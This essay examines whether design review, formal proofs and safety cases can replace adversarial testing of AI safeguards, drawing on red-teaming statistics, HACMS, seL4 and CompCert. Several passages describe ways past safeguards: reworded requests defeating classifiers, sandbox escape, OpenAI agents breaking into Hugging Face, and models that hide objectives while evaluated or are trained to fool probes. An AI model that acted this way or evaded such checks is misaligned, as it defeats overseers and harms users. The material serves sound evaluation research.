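# Whether design review can substitute for independent adversarial evaluation of AI safeguards

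## Design review, formal argument and adversarial testing defined

An AI safeguard is a measure that a developer adds to stop an AI system from causing a stated harm. Before a system goes on sale, somebody has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and there are broadly two ways to do it. Experts can study how a safeguard works by reading its specification and code, or a mathematical proof or written argument about it. Or people can try to defeat the safeguard and see how far they get. This testing takes time, money and access, so developers and regulators want to know how much of it careful study can replace.

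Four kinds of safeguard are common. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request to write a message that poses as someone's bank. It fails when the model writes the message for a user who asks differently. A content classifier is a separate program that reads what goes into or comes out of the model and blocks what it scores as harmful. It can let harmful material through, or block so much harmless material that the developer has to loosen it. Access control limits who may use a system. For example, a company might let only security professionals whose identity it has checked use a model that answers hacking questions. Access control fails when somebody else gets in. An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a sealed-off computer in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as running programs) can work without touching anything outside. Coding assistants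 often run in one. A sandbox fails when the agent reaches a network or machine that should have been out of bounds.

Whether a safeguard has failed depends on the threat model, which specifies the attackers, resources and routes of attack the safeguard has to withstand. For example, a classifier that stops a curious teenager but not a trained chemist with a month to spare has failed only if the threat model includes attackers like the chemist.

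### Four ways to examine one classifier

A chat service might use a classifier to block requests for weapons instructions. The service sends each user's message to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The service refuses any message that scores above 0.5 and passes the rest to the AI model.

Design review is expert examination of a safeguard's specification, architecture, code or documents without a sustained attempt to break the running system. The reviewer of this classifier reads the policy that defines a weapons request, the examples on which the developer trained the classifier, and the diagram of how messages flow. She may notice that nothing checks the model's answers, that nearly all the training examples are in English, or that the service lets messages through unscored when the classifier is overloaded. An outsider typing messages into the product could take weeks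 to find that last flaw, or never find it. Design review is weaker at detecting where the product differs from its documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, acknowledges that documentation describes intended designs and shows little about how a system performs under stress. Classifiers are especially hard to review because their behaviour comes from a huge array of learned numbers, and no reviewer can tell from those numbers which wording of a forbidden request would score 0.49.

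A formal proof establishes that a mathematical description of a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Write *s(m)* for the score of a message *m*. A prover could show that, for every *m*, the AI model receives *m* only if the classifier has scored it and *s(m)* ≤ 0.5. This rules out the overload flaw for all messages, including those no tester would think of sending. But the developer mainly wants *s(m)* > 0.5 for every *m* in *H*, the set of all requests for weapons instructions. Nobody has a mathematical definition of *H*, because whether a message belongs to it depends on meaning and context. The prover can choose a stand-in for *H*, such as all small edits of some listed requests, but the proof then covers only the stand-in. The proof also doesn't cover anything missing from the mathematical description, such as an employee with an administrator's password.

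A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its writer starts with a main claim, such as that no untrained person gets meaningful help with a weapon from the service. Narrower claims support the main one: every message reaches the classifier, the classifier catches most harmful messages, and the company bans people who keep trying before they succeed. Evidence then supports each of these claims. The writer examines whether the parts add up to the whole, which neither the prover nor the attacker does, but can miss a route to the harm that the argument leaves out, or evidence that is weaker than it looks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the faults that reviewers commonly find in such reasoning include circular arguments, overconfidence about what adversaries can do, and treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A safety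 case can also include the results of attacks as evidence, so safety cases and adversarial testing are not strictly alternatives.

Adversarial evaluation is a sustained attempt to defeat a safeguard by people or programs that adapt to it. An ordinary test might measure how many of a fixed list of a thousand weapons requests a classifier catches, whereas an attacker looks at what the classifier blocked and changes the next attempt. One success shows that the classifier can be beaten, even if its design documents say otherwise. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a category of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, which OpenAI then strengthened before release. Adversarial evaluation misses any weakness the attackers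 do not try to exploit. Its results also depend heavily on the testers' skill, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, so when attacks fail it is hard to tell whether the classifier is strong or the attacks were poor. The most dangerous methods may surface only after release, when many more people are probing.

### Checking the developer's work, or starting afresh

The Frontier Model Forum applies a slightly different criterion, sorting outside assessments by whose method the assessor uses. Confirmatory assessments check the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, examine whether they measure what they are meant to, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the system is safe. Robustness assessments use different methods, chosen by the assessor, and include both open-ended studies and adversarial testing. The Forum adds a third function,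 supplementation, in which outsiders give the developer expertise or extra staff without judging its claims.

Suppose the developer of the weapons classifier reports that it blocked 99 of 100 test requests. One confirmatory assessor reruns the test and gets the same result. Another asks whether the 100 requests resemble what a determined person would write, and a third asks whether 99 per cent is good enough to justify release. A robustness assessor sets the list aside and tries to get past the classifier by other means. If the list is unrepresentative in a way that nobody suspects, rerunning the test will only reproduce a figure of little use. The distinction between confirmation and robustness is therefore not the same as the distinction between reading about a system and running it, because an assessor who reruns a test uses the live system but still relies on the developer's choice of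 requests.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous levels of capability, while models near or past those levels might also benefit from robustness work. It words this cautiously and describes its members' practices without setting a standard. It says plainly that reviewers without hands-on testing cannot match dedicated attackers at finding new ways past safeguards. Its member firms would save the most from cheaper review, so this concession deserves some weight. But the Forum also says that reviewing the reasoning can expose logical gaps that testing alone might miss.

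### Who examines, and on what terms

An examination is independent when the developer neither employs nor controls the people who carry it out. Independence does not depend on the method used. Companies routinely review their own designs and also attack their own products, and outsiders can do either. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish internal red teams (groups that play the attacker) from external ones, and suggest internal teams where intellectual property or legal considerations make outside testing impractical.

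A 2025 case shows why design review needs to be distinguished from adversarial testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of open-weight models that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to a level of biological or cyber capability that its safety framework classes as "High". OpenAI's own staff did the hostile retraining. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, but did not repeat the work. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments, so independent runs would probably have revealed little about the worst case. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to the reviewers' advice, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it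 had declined the others.

In that case, independent review did replace independent attack, which was reasonable on the stated facts. But OpenAI's staff still attacked the models, so the case does not support dropping attack altogether. The review also could not establish whether a different team would have pushed the models further than OpenAI's staff did.

Independence is also a matter of degree, and it depends partly on who chose the assessors, who pays them and who decides what they may publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers all three. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to spend six weeks from early December 2026 reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of whether its models deceive or manipulate. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls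 its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, testers needed its written approval before publishing. OpenAI offered all of them payment that did not depend on the results.

An open letter from a group of evaluators and researchers, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for more: evaluators should have no significant other business with the developer and should keep full editorial control, with redactions limited in time and purpose. Even these conditions may be too weak. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, and argues that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job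 offers. He also points out that the standard cannot remove an evaluator's incentive to judge a model leniently in the hope of being invited to test the next one.

These doubts matter less when an attack succeeds, because anyone with the same access can repeat it. A favourable review, like a report that an attack failed, depends on the judgement of whoever produced it. A developer that offers review in place of adversarial testing is therefore asking the public to rely more on the reviewer's independence.

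### Four senses of substitution

Substitution means using review or argument to replace, shorten, narrow or postpone adversarial evaluation. People often treat these four as the same, though each implies a different claim about the flaws that attackers would find and reviewers would miss.

- To replace is to have no adversarial evaluation at all. The developer of the weapons classifier publishes a review and releases the product. This is safe only if attackers would have found nothing serious beyond what the reviewers found.
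- To shorten is to let attackers work for, say, one week where they would otherwise have had six. Here review has to catch the serious flaws that attackers would have reached in the other five weeks. It need not catch the ones they find in the first.
- To narrow is to point the attackers at some parts and excuse others. If reviewers judge the message-routing code sound, attackers spend all their time on the classifier's scores. The reviewers then have to be right about the part they cleared, and may be quite wrong about the rest.
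- To postpone is to release on the strength of review and attack afterwards. This depends less on what reviewers can find than on how much harm could happen in the interval and whether the developer can undo the release. A company can retrain a classifier on its own servers next week. It cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

Evidence that reviewers are good at spotting routing errors, for example, would support narrowing and do little for replacement.

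Evaluations are also shortened and narrowed when no design review is offered in exchange. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release but received four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the available time, which made this a bounded evaluation, meaning one with limits on time, scope or assumed attacker skill fixed in advance.

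Design review is an appealing substitute partly because it can start long before there is a finished product to attack. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. Manual attack is also expensive because it takes a great deal of skilled labour. The shortage of evaluators is a weaker reason to substitute, because good reviewers are scarce too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, counts a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, while the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to combine knowledge of the particular danger with experience of structured safety arguments. Both methods also raise secrecy concerns. A developer may not want outsiders handling an unreleased model, especially one with its safeguards removed, but a reviewer needs the design documents, which could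 help an attacker if they leaked. Outside evaluators may need only an account to attack a finished product.

In late 2026 outside evaluation was expanding, largely on terms that the developers set. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI both later promised evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, which, as NPR noted, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work centres on models during training and internal use, so it largely excludes public-facing weapons classifiers. Transluce stated that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. One critic complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new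 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements existed yet and that it expected to deepen these arrangements. In the voluntary White House accord of September, six companies also pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. It is hard to trace what companies do with the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, though some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it.

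## How much a period of unsuccessful attack proves

When attackers fail to break a safeguard, the weight of that result depends on how likely they were to succeed against a weak one. In the simplest case there is a formula. Suppose each attempt on the weapons classifier succeeds with the same probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester then looks for the largest *p* at which a clean run would still happen 5 per cent of the time:

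(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tester who makes 3,000 attempts without success can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 0.1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 in 100 testers doing the same work would have succeeded at least once. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the classifier is that good, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

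A bound of 0.1 per cent still allows for as many as 1,000 successes if a service receives a million weapons requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million attempts without a success.

### When attackers choose their attempts

The rule holds only if the test attempts are a random sample of the requests that the classifier will later meet, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. Suppose that one phrasing in 100,000 gets past the classifier. A tester who samples 3,000 phrasings at random has a 97 per cent chance of missing all the bad ones. But an attacker who finds one can use it every time and post it online, so the success rate rises from 0.001 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

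Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states formally that a clean result on test requests puts no limit on the harm rate among real requests unless something links the two sets of requests. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found them clearly different. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people who write to chatbots are not attacking them. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

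Testers also often write many variants of a few templates, so their attempts tend to repeat one another. Kaur corrects for this with a standard method from survey statistics. If each template has 25 variants and their outcomes have a modest correlation of 0.1, the tester divides the number of attempts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 3,000 attempts then count as about 880, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.34 per cent.

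A skilled attacker who adapts each attempt to the last is an extreme case, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. To repeat the trial independently, somebody else has to start from the beginning. If ten such campaigns all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 26 per cent. The bound from a list of 3,000 prompts is 0.1 per cent, but most people would rather rely on the ten campaigns. The two percentages measure different things, since the first is for a whole campaign and the second for a single prompt, and neither takes account of how good the attackers were.

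### Weighing a failed attack

Kaur proposes comparing how often the attackers would fail against a weak safeguard and against an acceptable one. If a campaign breaks 90 per cent of weak safeguards and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable safeguard, so one failure multiplies the odds that the safeguard is acceptable by nine. If a campaign breaks 90 per cent of weak safeguards and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and even five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

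Kaur made up these percentages to show how the calculation works. A laboratory could get real ones only by running the same campaign against a model it knows to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can work out how much a failed attack proves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) raise a related doubt in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, where they ask when attack success rates measure a system's safety at all.

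For fixed lists of prompts, Kaur calculates how many clean results it takes to shift the odds between two possibilities, that a model produces harmful output at a given rate or that it does so half as often.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Clean prompts to double the odds | To multiply them by 10 | To multiply them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
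| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even double the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other evidence.

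Kaur does not calculate the value of any other kind of evidence, and leaves expert judgement to future work, so this alone does not make the case for design review. The calculation also favours skilled attack. When the worse model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000, one failed campaign of the better kind above provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts.

Kaur's abstract also makes the misleading claim that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. The example compares two models on 520 prompts, one with a harm rate of 1 per cent and the other with half that rate. The worse model would produce about five harmful outputs and the better one between two and three. A single harmful output is fewer than expected from either, so it also favours the better model, by a factor of about seven, compared with nearly fourteen for a clean result. Kaur explains this in the body of the paper,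 but the abstract reads as though the two results favoured different models. The comparison is also of little use to the developer of the weapons classifier, who is worried about a single reusable way through, not about whether the leak rate is 1 per cent or half of that.

### Why a much larger testing effort can still miss the flaw

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explains why defenders can do far more testing than an attacker and still lose. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy wants to break into an army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends it, has the source code, a large staff and 10 million hours of testing a year.

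A tester finds one of the million bugs every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in that time and has a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's. But on Anderson's own inputs, Brian finds only 10,000 bugs in his ten million hours, or 1 per cent of the total, so his chance of having found Paddy's is about 1 per cent. Anderson also says that Brian will find it after ten years, but Brian's chance by then is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of finding one particular bug, Brian would need three billion hours, which is 300 years. These errors understate Anderson's case, since Brian's chances are about a tenth of what Anderson thought.

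Brian is at a disadvantage because he has to find Paddy's particular bug, while Paddy can use any bug. His disadvantage depends on there being many bugs that are about equally hard to find. If a few are much easier than the rest, both men will probably find those early, and Brian's extra hours will help him more. Anderson also supposes that only 1 per cent of bugs might be useful to an attacker, in which case Paddy would need the help of about 100 volunteers, and Brian would still have about 100 times their combined hours.

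Anderson's other two ways out involve changing the design. A single fix may remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler prevents one common kind of memory error. Or the builders can make the security-critical part small enough for somebody to find all the bugs in it. Reviewers are well placed to recommend both changes, which reduce the number of flaws there are to find, something more hours of testing cannot do. But this only helps with systems that people can simplify in this way. The routing code around a weapons classifier could be short enough to check line by line, but the classifier's learned weights can't be reduced to a part that small.

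### Very high reliability

The strongest case for relying on argument over testing comes from engineers who worried about accidents. In the early 1990s, requirements for airliners allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take on average 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate. Reliably distinguishing this system from one ten times more likely to fail would require three failures, which would take about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

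Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. They calculated that, for a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for time *t*₀ without failing has a *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀) chance of surviving a further time *t*. After 1,000 hours without failing, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving another million. Anyone who claims a typical life of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have believed the claim before the test began.

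The natural sources for that belief are review, proof and the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini examined these too and judged them insufficient. If a method has worked on all *n* earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion, the expected chance that it works on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a description of the system that may not match the real one. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not nearly enough.

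Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives the rate at which they all fail together only if the failures are independent. A developer might say that refusal training, the classifier and account monitoring each fail once in 100 attempts, so all three fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli examined the same reasoning in software that runs several separately written versions of a program and takes a vote. In one experiment they describe, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. They also showed that independence is hard to check in a reliable system. If joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. Independence is also doubtful for AI safeguards because an attacker will look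 for a request that defeats every layer.

Butler and Finelli saw two options, accepting a lower reliability requirement or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be so reliable. They cited British nuclear guidance, under which people assessing a plant's safety could not assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

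In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and thought its main message still held. Faster computers had made long simulated tests easier to run, so the doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that judged the results were correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what can be established, because that limit varies with the system and the evidence.

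Their argument is a good reason not to rely on testing alone for an extreme claim, but a much weaker reason to drop testing for a modest one. Claims about AI safeguards are often modest. For example, a developer can find out by experiment whether the classifier takes an attacker more than ten hours to beat.

### An exchange rate between review and testing

If design review and testing both shift belief about whether a safeguard is sound, the evidence from one can in principle be measured in terms of the other. For illustration, assume that a safeguard is either sound, meaning that no attacker in the threat model can break it, or weak, meaning that testers would break it at a steady rate of *r* per hour. A sound safeguard is certain to survive *T* hours of attack, while a weak one survives with probability e^(−*rT*). By Bayes' rule, *T* hours of unsuccessful attack therefore multiply the odds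 that the safeguard is sound by e^(*rT*).

If *r* is 0.01, a weak safeguard lasts 100 hours on average. If a design review raises confidence in the safeguard from 50 to 90 per cent, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1. For testing to raise the odds by the same amount, e^(*rT*) must equal 9, so *T* = ln 9/*r*, or about 220 hours. Five people attacking for 40 hours a week would need just over a week. On these assumptions, the developer could reasonably skip that testing.

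The number of testing hours the review is worth depends almost entirely on *r*. At *r* = 0.1 it is worth 22 hours. At *r* = 0.00001 it is worth 220,000 hours, or 25 years of testing around the clock. The reviewer learns nothing extra in the second case; the figure is higher only because testing is nearly useless for detecting the weakness. The weakness may still matter after release. If 10,000 people each spend ten hours attacking such a safeguard, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them breaks it.

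In practice nobody knows *r*, and using an average can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a weak safeguard is equally likely to be easy to break, at a rate of 0.1 per hour of testing, or hard to break, at 0.0001. The average rate is about 0.05, which would make the review equivalent to 44 hours of unsuccessful attack. But 44 such hours only double the odds that the safeguard is sound, because they nearly rule out the easy kind of weakness but are almost no evidence against the hard kind. Matching the review would take about 15,000 hours. A long period of unsuccessful attack can therefore be poor evidence, as with the flaw in Infineon's security chips that evaluators missed for 14 years.

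The 90 per cent figure needs support as well. A favourable review, however confident it sounds, multiplies the odds that a safeguard is sound by the share of sound safeguards the reviewer approves, divided by the share of weak ones. If the reviewer approves 90 per cent of sound safeguards and 10 per cent of weak ones, the factor is nine. If the reviewer instead approves 60 per cent of weak ones, the factor is only 1.5, equivalent to about 40 hours of unsuccessful attack at *r* = 0.01.

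These shares are hard to measure, and the rule of three applies to reviewers too. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a reviewer approves at most 10 per cent of weak safeguards, one would need to give the reviewer 29 weak safeguards and see every one rejected. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting even the comparable figure for proofs, which is how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false. Until someone collects such data on reviews of AI safeguards, converting a review into hours of unsuccessful attack will require guessing the shares, however precise the formula is.

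The exchange rate has two further problems. First, reviewers are likely to catch the more obvious flaws, so the weak safeguards they approve may be harder to break than weak safeguards in general. This lowers *r* for any later testing, so the review and the testing together provide less evidence than their separate values suggest. Second, many AI safeguards are not sound in the strict sense, because enough effort will break them. A review cannot easily measure how much effort that takes, but hours of unsuccessful attack still set a bound on it. By the rule of three, 220 such hours suggest with 95 per cent confidence that similar attackers would succeed less often than about once every 73 hours.

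### Properties that a model can hide from testers

For some weaknesses, *r* may also be zero throughout testing. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider a model that has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it is being evaluated. Its test record would match that of a model with no such objective. In the illustration, e^(*rT*) stays at 1 for any *T*, so hours without a successful attack are no evidence that the hidden objective is absent.

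Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws increasingly call for assurances of this kind. They define an "audit gap" as the difference between the model access required for the evidence that a law or other instrument accepts and the access that independent checkers can get. Their scale of access has five levels: observing outputs, reading documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access to the internals, and inspection by the state. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments green, amber or red by how feasible independent checking is.

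The ratings are less solid than the argument about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu say they checked only four of the 21 ratings against the primary legal text. They also record that California's SB-53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act require the same access, to outputs and documents, yet they rate the first red and the second amber. They explain the red rating by saying that tests and documents cannot verify claims about catastrophic risk, but this seems to apply to Article 55 as well. The colours therefore reflect their judgement more than their stated rule. The argument about hidden objectives does not depend on the ratings, but it does require a model that can recognise a test or otherwise behave differently in one.

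It also applies only to some claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural testing as adequate for narrower claims, such as that a system is robust to specified inputs. The claim that the weapons classifier blocks a given range of requests is a narrow claim of this kind.

They want independent checkers to examine the model's internal activity, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to that activity. They do not propose design review as the remedy. They rank reading documents only one step above watching outputs, and they find a gap even where a law assumes both. In an experiment they cite, linear probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. On those figures, a clean reading multiplies the odds that an answer is honest by about 20 or more. Design review has no comparable measured error rates.

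But a probe that works in an experiment may fail on another model, and Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They therefore propose a voluntary pilot in which checkers combine probes with two other kinds of internal evidence and publish the results, including failures. They think parts of this are feasible now on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of checks is not yet feasible on the largest models. If the pilot produces no reproducible evidence, they say governments should ask developers to support narrower claims.

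## Mathematical proof: systems that held and systems that failed

A proof covers every input, so it is the strongest candidate for replacing some of the testing. Its value depends on the assumptions that connect the mathematical description to the system people use.

The seL4 kernel shows how much of this chain a proof can cover. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program on the machine can access. seL4 is designed to isolate programs from each other, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot read or change the others.

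| Link in the chain | What has to be true | Proved for seL4? |
|---|---|---|
| From need to specification | The written properties capture what users want | No, people have to judge this |
| From specification to model | An abstract model of the kernel keeps programs apart | Yes |
| From model to code | The C code does only what the model allows | Yes |
| From code to machine instructions | The compiled program behaves as the C code requires | Yes |
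| From instructions to hardware | The processor and memory behave as the proof assumes | No |
| From hardware to use | The kernel starts correctly and its owner configures it as the proof requires | No |

*Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides on seL4, lists three gaps that remained in the system's proof. Nobody had yet proved the start-up code correct. The proof described caches and memory-management hardware only in simplified form. It also did not rule out timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take.

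Even the parts of a system that a proof covers take a lot of work to verify. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C took two person-years to design and write. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines and took another eleven person-years, and the team spent nine more improving its tools. With that much work required, developers can prove a small kernel but not a whole product, so proof works best when they follow Anderson's advice to keep the security-critical part small.

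### Attacks on proven aircraft

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. It rebuilt drones, a helicopter and ground vehicles with software that engineers had partly proved correct, and a red team attacked them before and after the rebuild. The threat model assumed that attackers had all the source code and design documents but no physical access, and that the hardware worked correctly.

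Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, report that the red team, in its first six weeks, found serious vulnerabilities in every unmodified vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter drone in flight. Engineers then spent 16 months rebuilding the drone. They proved, among other things, that it would discard any message without valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

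In the next, harder test, the new design used seL4 to separate flight-critical software from an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. The red team received administrator access to the Linux side. The team wrecked the camera application, but after six weeks it had neither escaped from the Linux partition nor disrupted the flight controls.

Later demonstrations add less evidence. DARPA (2025) reports that the red team repeated its attack on Boeing's Little Bird helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight in February 2017 in which the safety pilot did not touch the controls. The pilots' presence shows how confident the engineers were, but six weeks of attack on the ground is better evidence that the software was secure. In a post to the seL4 mailing list, Gernot (2021) claimed that hackers at the DEF CON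 security conference had also failed to defeat the drone. The post does not give the number of attackers or the hours they spent, so the claim is hard to weigh.

The red team's failures to break in within six weeks are informative because it had broken into every unmodified vehicle in the same time. This is the comparison with a weak system that Kaur asks for. But the engineers also gave the drone, which had had no security, a new processor, a new operating system and credential checks. Fisher and colleagues describe no attack on a drone with the same redesign but without the proofs, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

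The red team's account is also less flattering than DARPA's, in which the proven code on the helicopter foiled every attempt in six weeks. *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report from Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, calls the security unprecedented against many important classes of attack but adds that vulnerabilities remained when the programme ended. One aircraft violated its geofence, the software limit on where it may fly. Attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. In both cases the specification did not match what people wanted. Other weaknesses were in communications, which the programme had largely excluded from its scope, or arose because non-experts misused the proof tools and believed they had guarantees they did not have.

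None of these was an error in a proof, so the two accounts are compatible. HACMS never used proof as a reason to skip adversarial testing. Draper Laboratory credits the assessments between phases, and regular work with the developers, with finding many vulnerabilities that the developers then removed. Draper did not build the vehicles, though DARPA funded both it and the developers. The programme therefore supports using proof to narrow adversarial testing. After seL4 had held for six weeks against attackers already inside the machine, their time was better spent on the geofence and the radio link.

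### A comparison of compilers

Unlike HACMS, a study of compilers had a control group. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and if it makes a mistake, what was proved about the original code may not hold for those instructions. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like its input. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested it alongside ten compilers that had no such proof.

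Csmith is a tool that generates random but valid C programs. The testers run each program through several compilers and compare the results. If one compiler's version gives a different answer, that compiler is probably at fault. Over three years, the testers reported more than 325 bugs. In each commercial compiler, Csmith found crashes and wrong translations within a few hours.

The testing also found errors in CompCert. Six wrong translations came from the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs arose because the description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the resulting bad instructions. But the testers found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had revealed no wrong translations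 in the version then under development.

The proof was therefore right, and the errors lay in code it left out and in an incomplete assumption about the hardware. The long clean run deserves weight because the same tests quickly found bugs in the other compilers. Csmith also targets the middle stages, where the proof applied. Its designers admit that it is poor at checking whether a compiler follows the full C standard, so the clean run is weaker evidence about the front end.

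The comparison is still imperfect. CompCert optimises less, and Fisher and colleagues report that the code it produces runs 12 per cent slower than the GCC compiler's at a common setting. A simpler compiler would probably have fewer bugs even without a proof. Csmith also generates programs at random, while an attacker adapts. Even so, a tester with limited time would be right to spend it on the unproved parts of CompCert, and aviation regulators already let developers use formal methods for some of the checks required for certification.

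### Bugs around the proof

Distributed systems are programs that run on several machines and must keep their copies of data consistent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and documents, tested the running systems, and found 16 bugs.

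Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. For example, one server could crash when a request arrived in pieces, because its developers had assumed that requests always arrive whole. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause the tools to approve incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications, one of which did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once.

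The researchers looked specifically for bugs in the proved protocols for more than eight months and found none. In most cases, then, the proof was valid but rested on wrong assumptions. The two tool bugs that let incorrect programs through are more worrying, because a developer using such a tool cannot know whether a valid proof exists.

The faulty parts typically came to only a few hundred lines, which is useful for deciding where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding the bugs, though, so the figure doesn't show how many unknown bugs it would catch.

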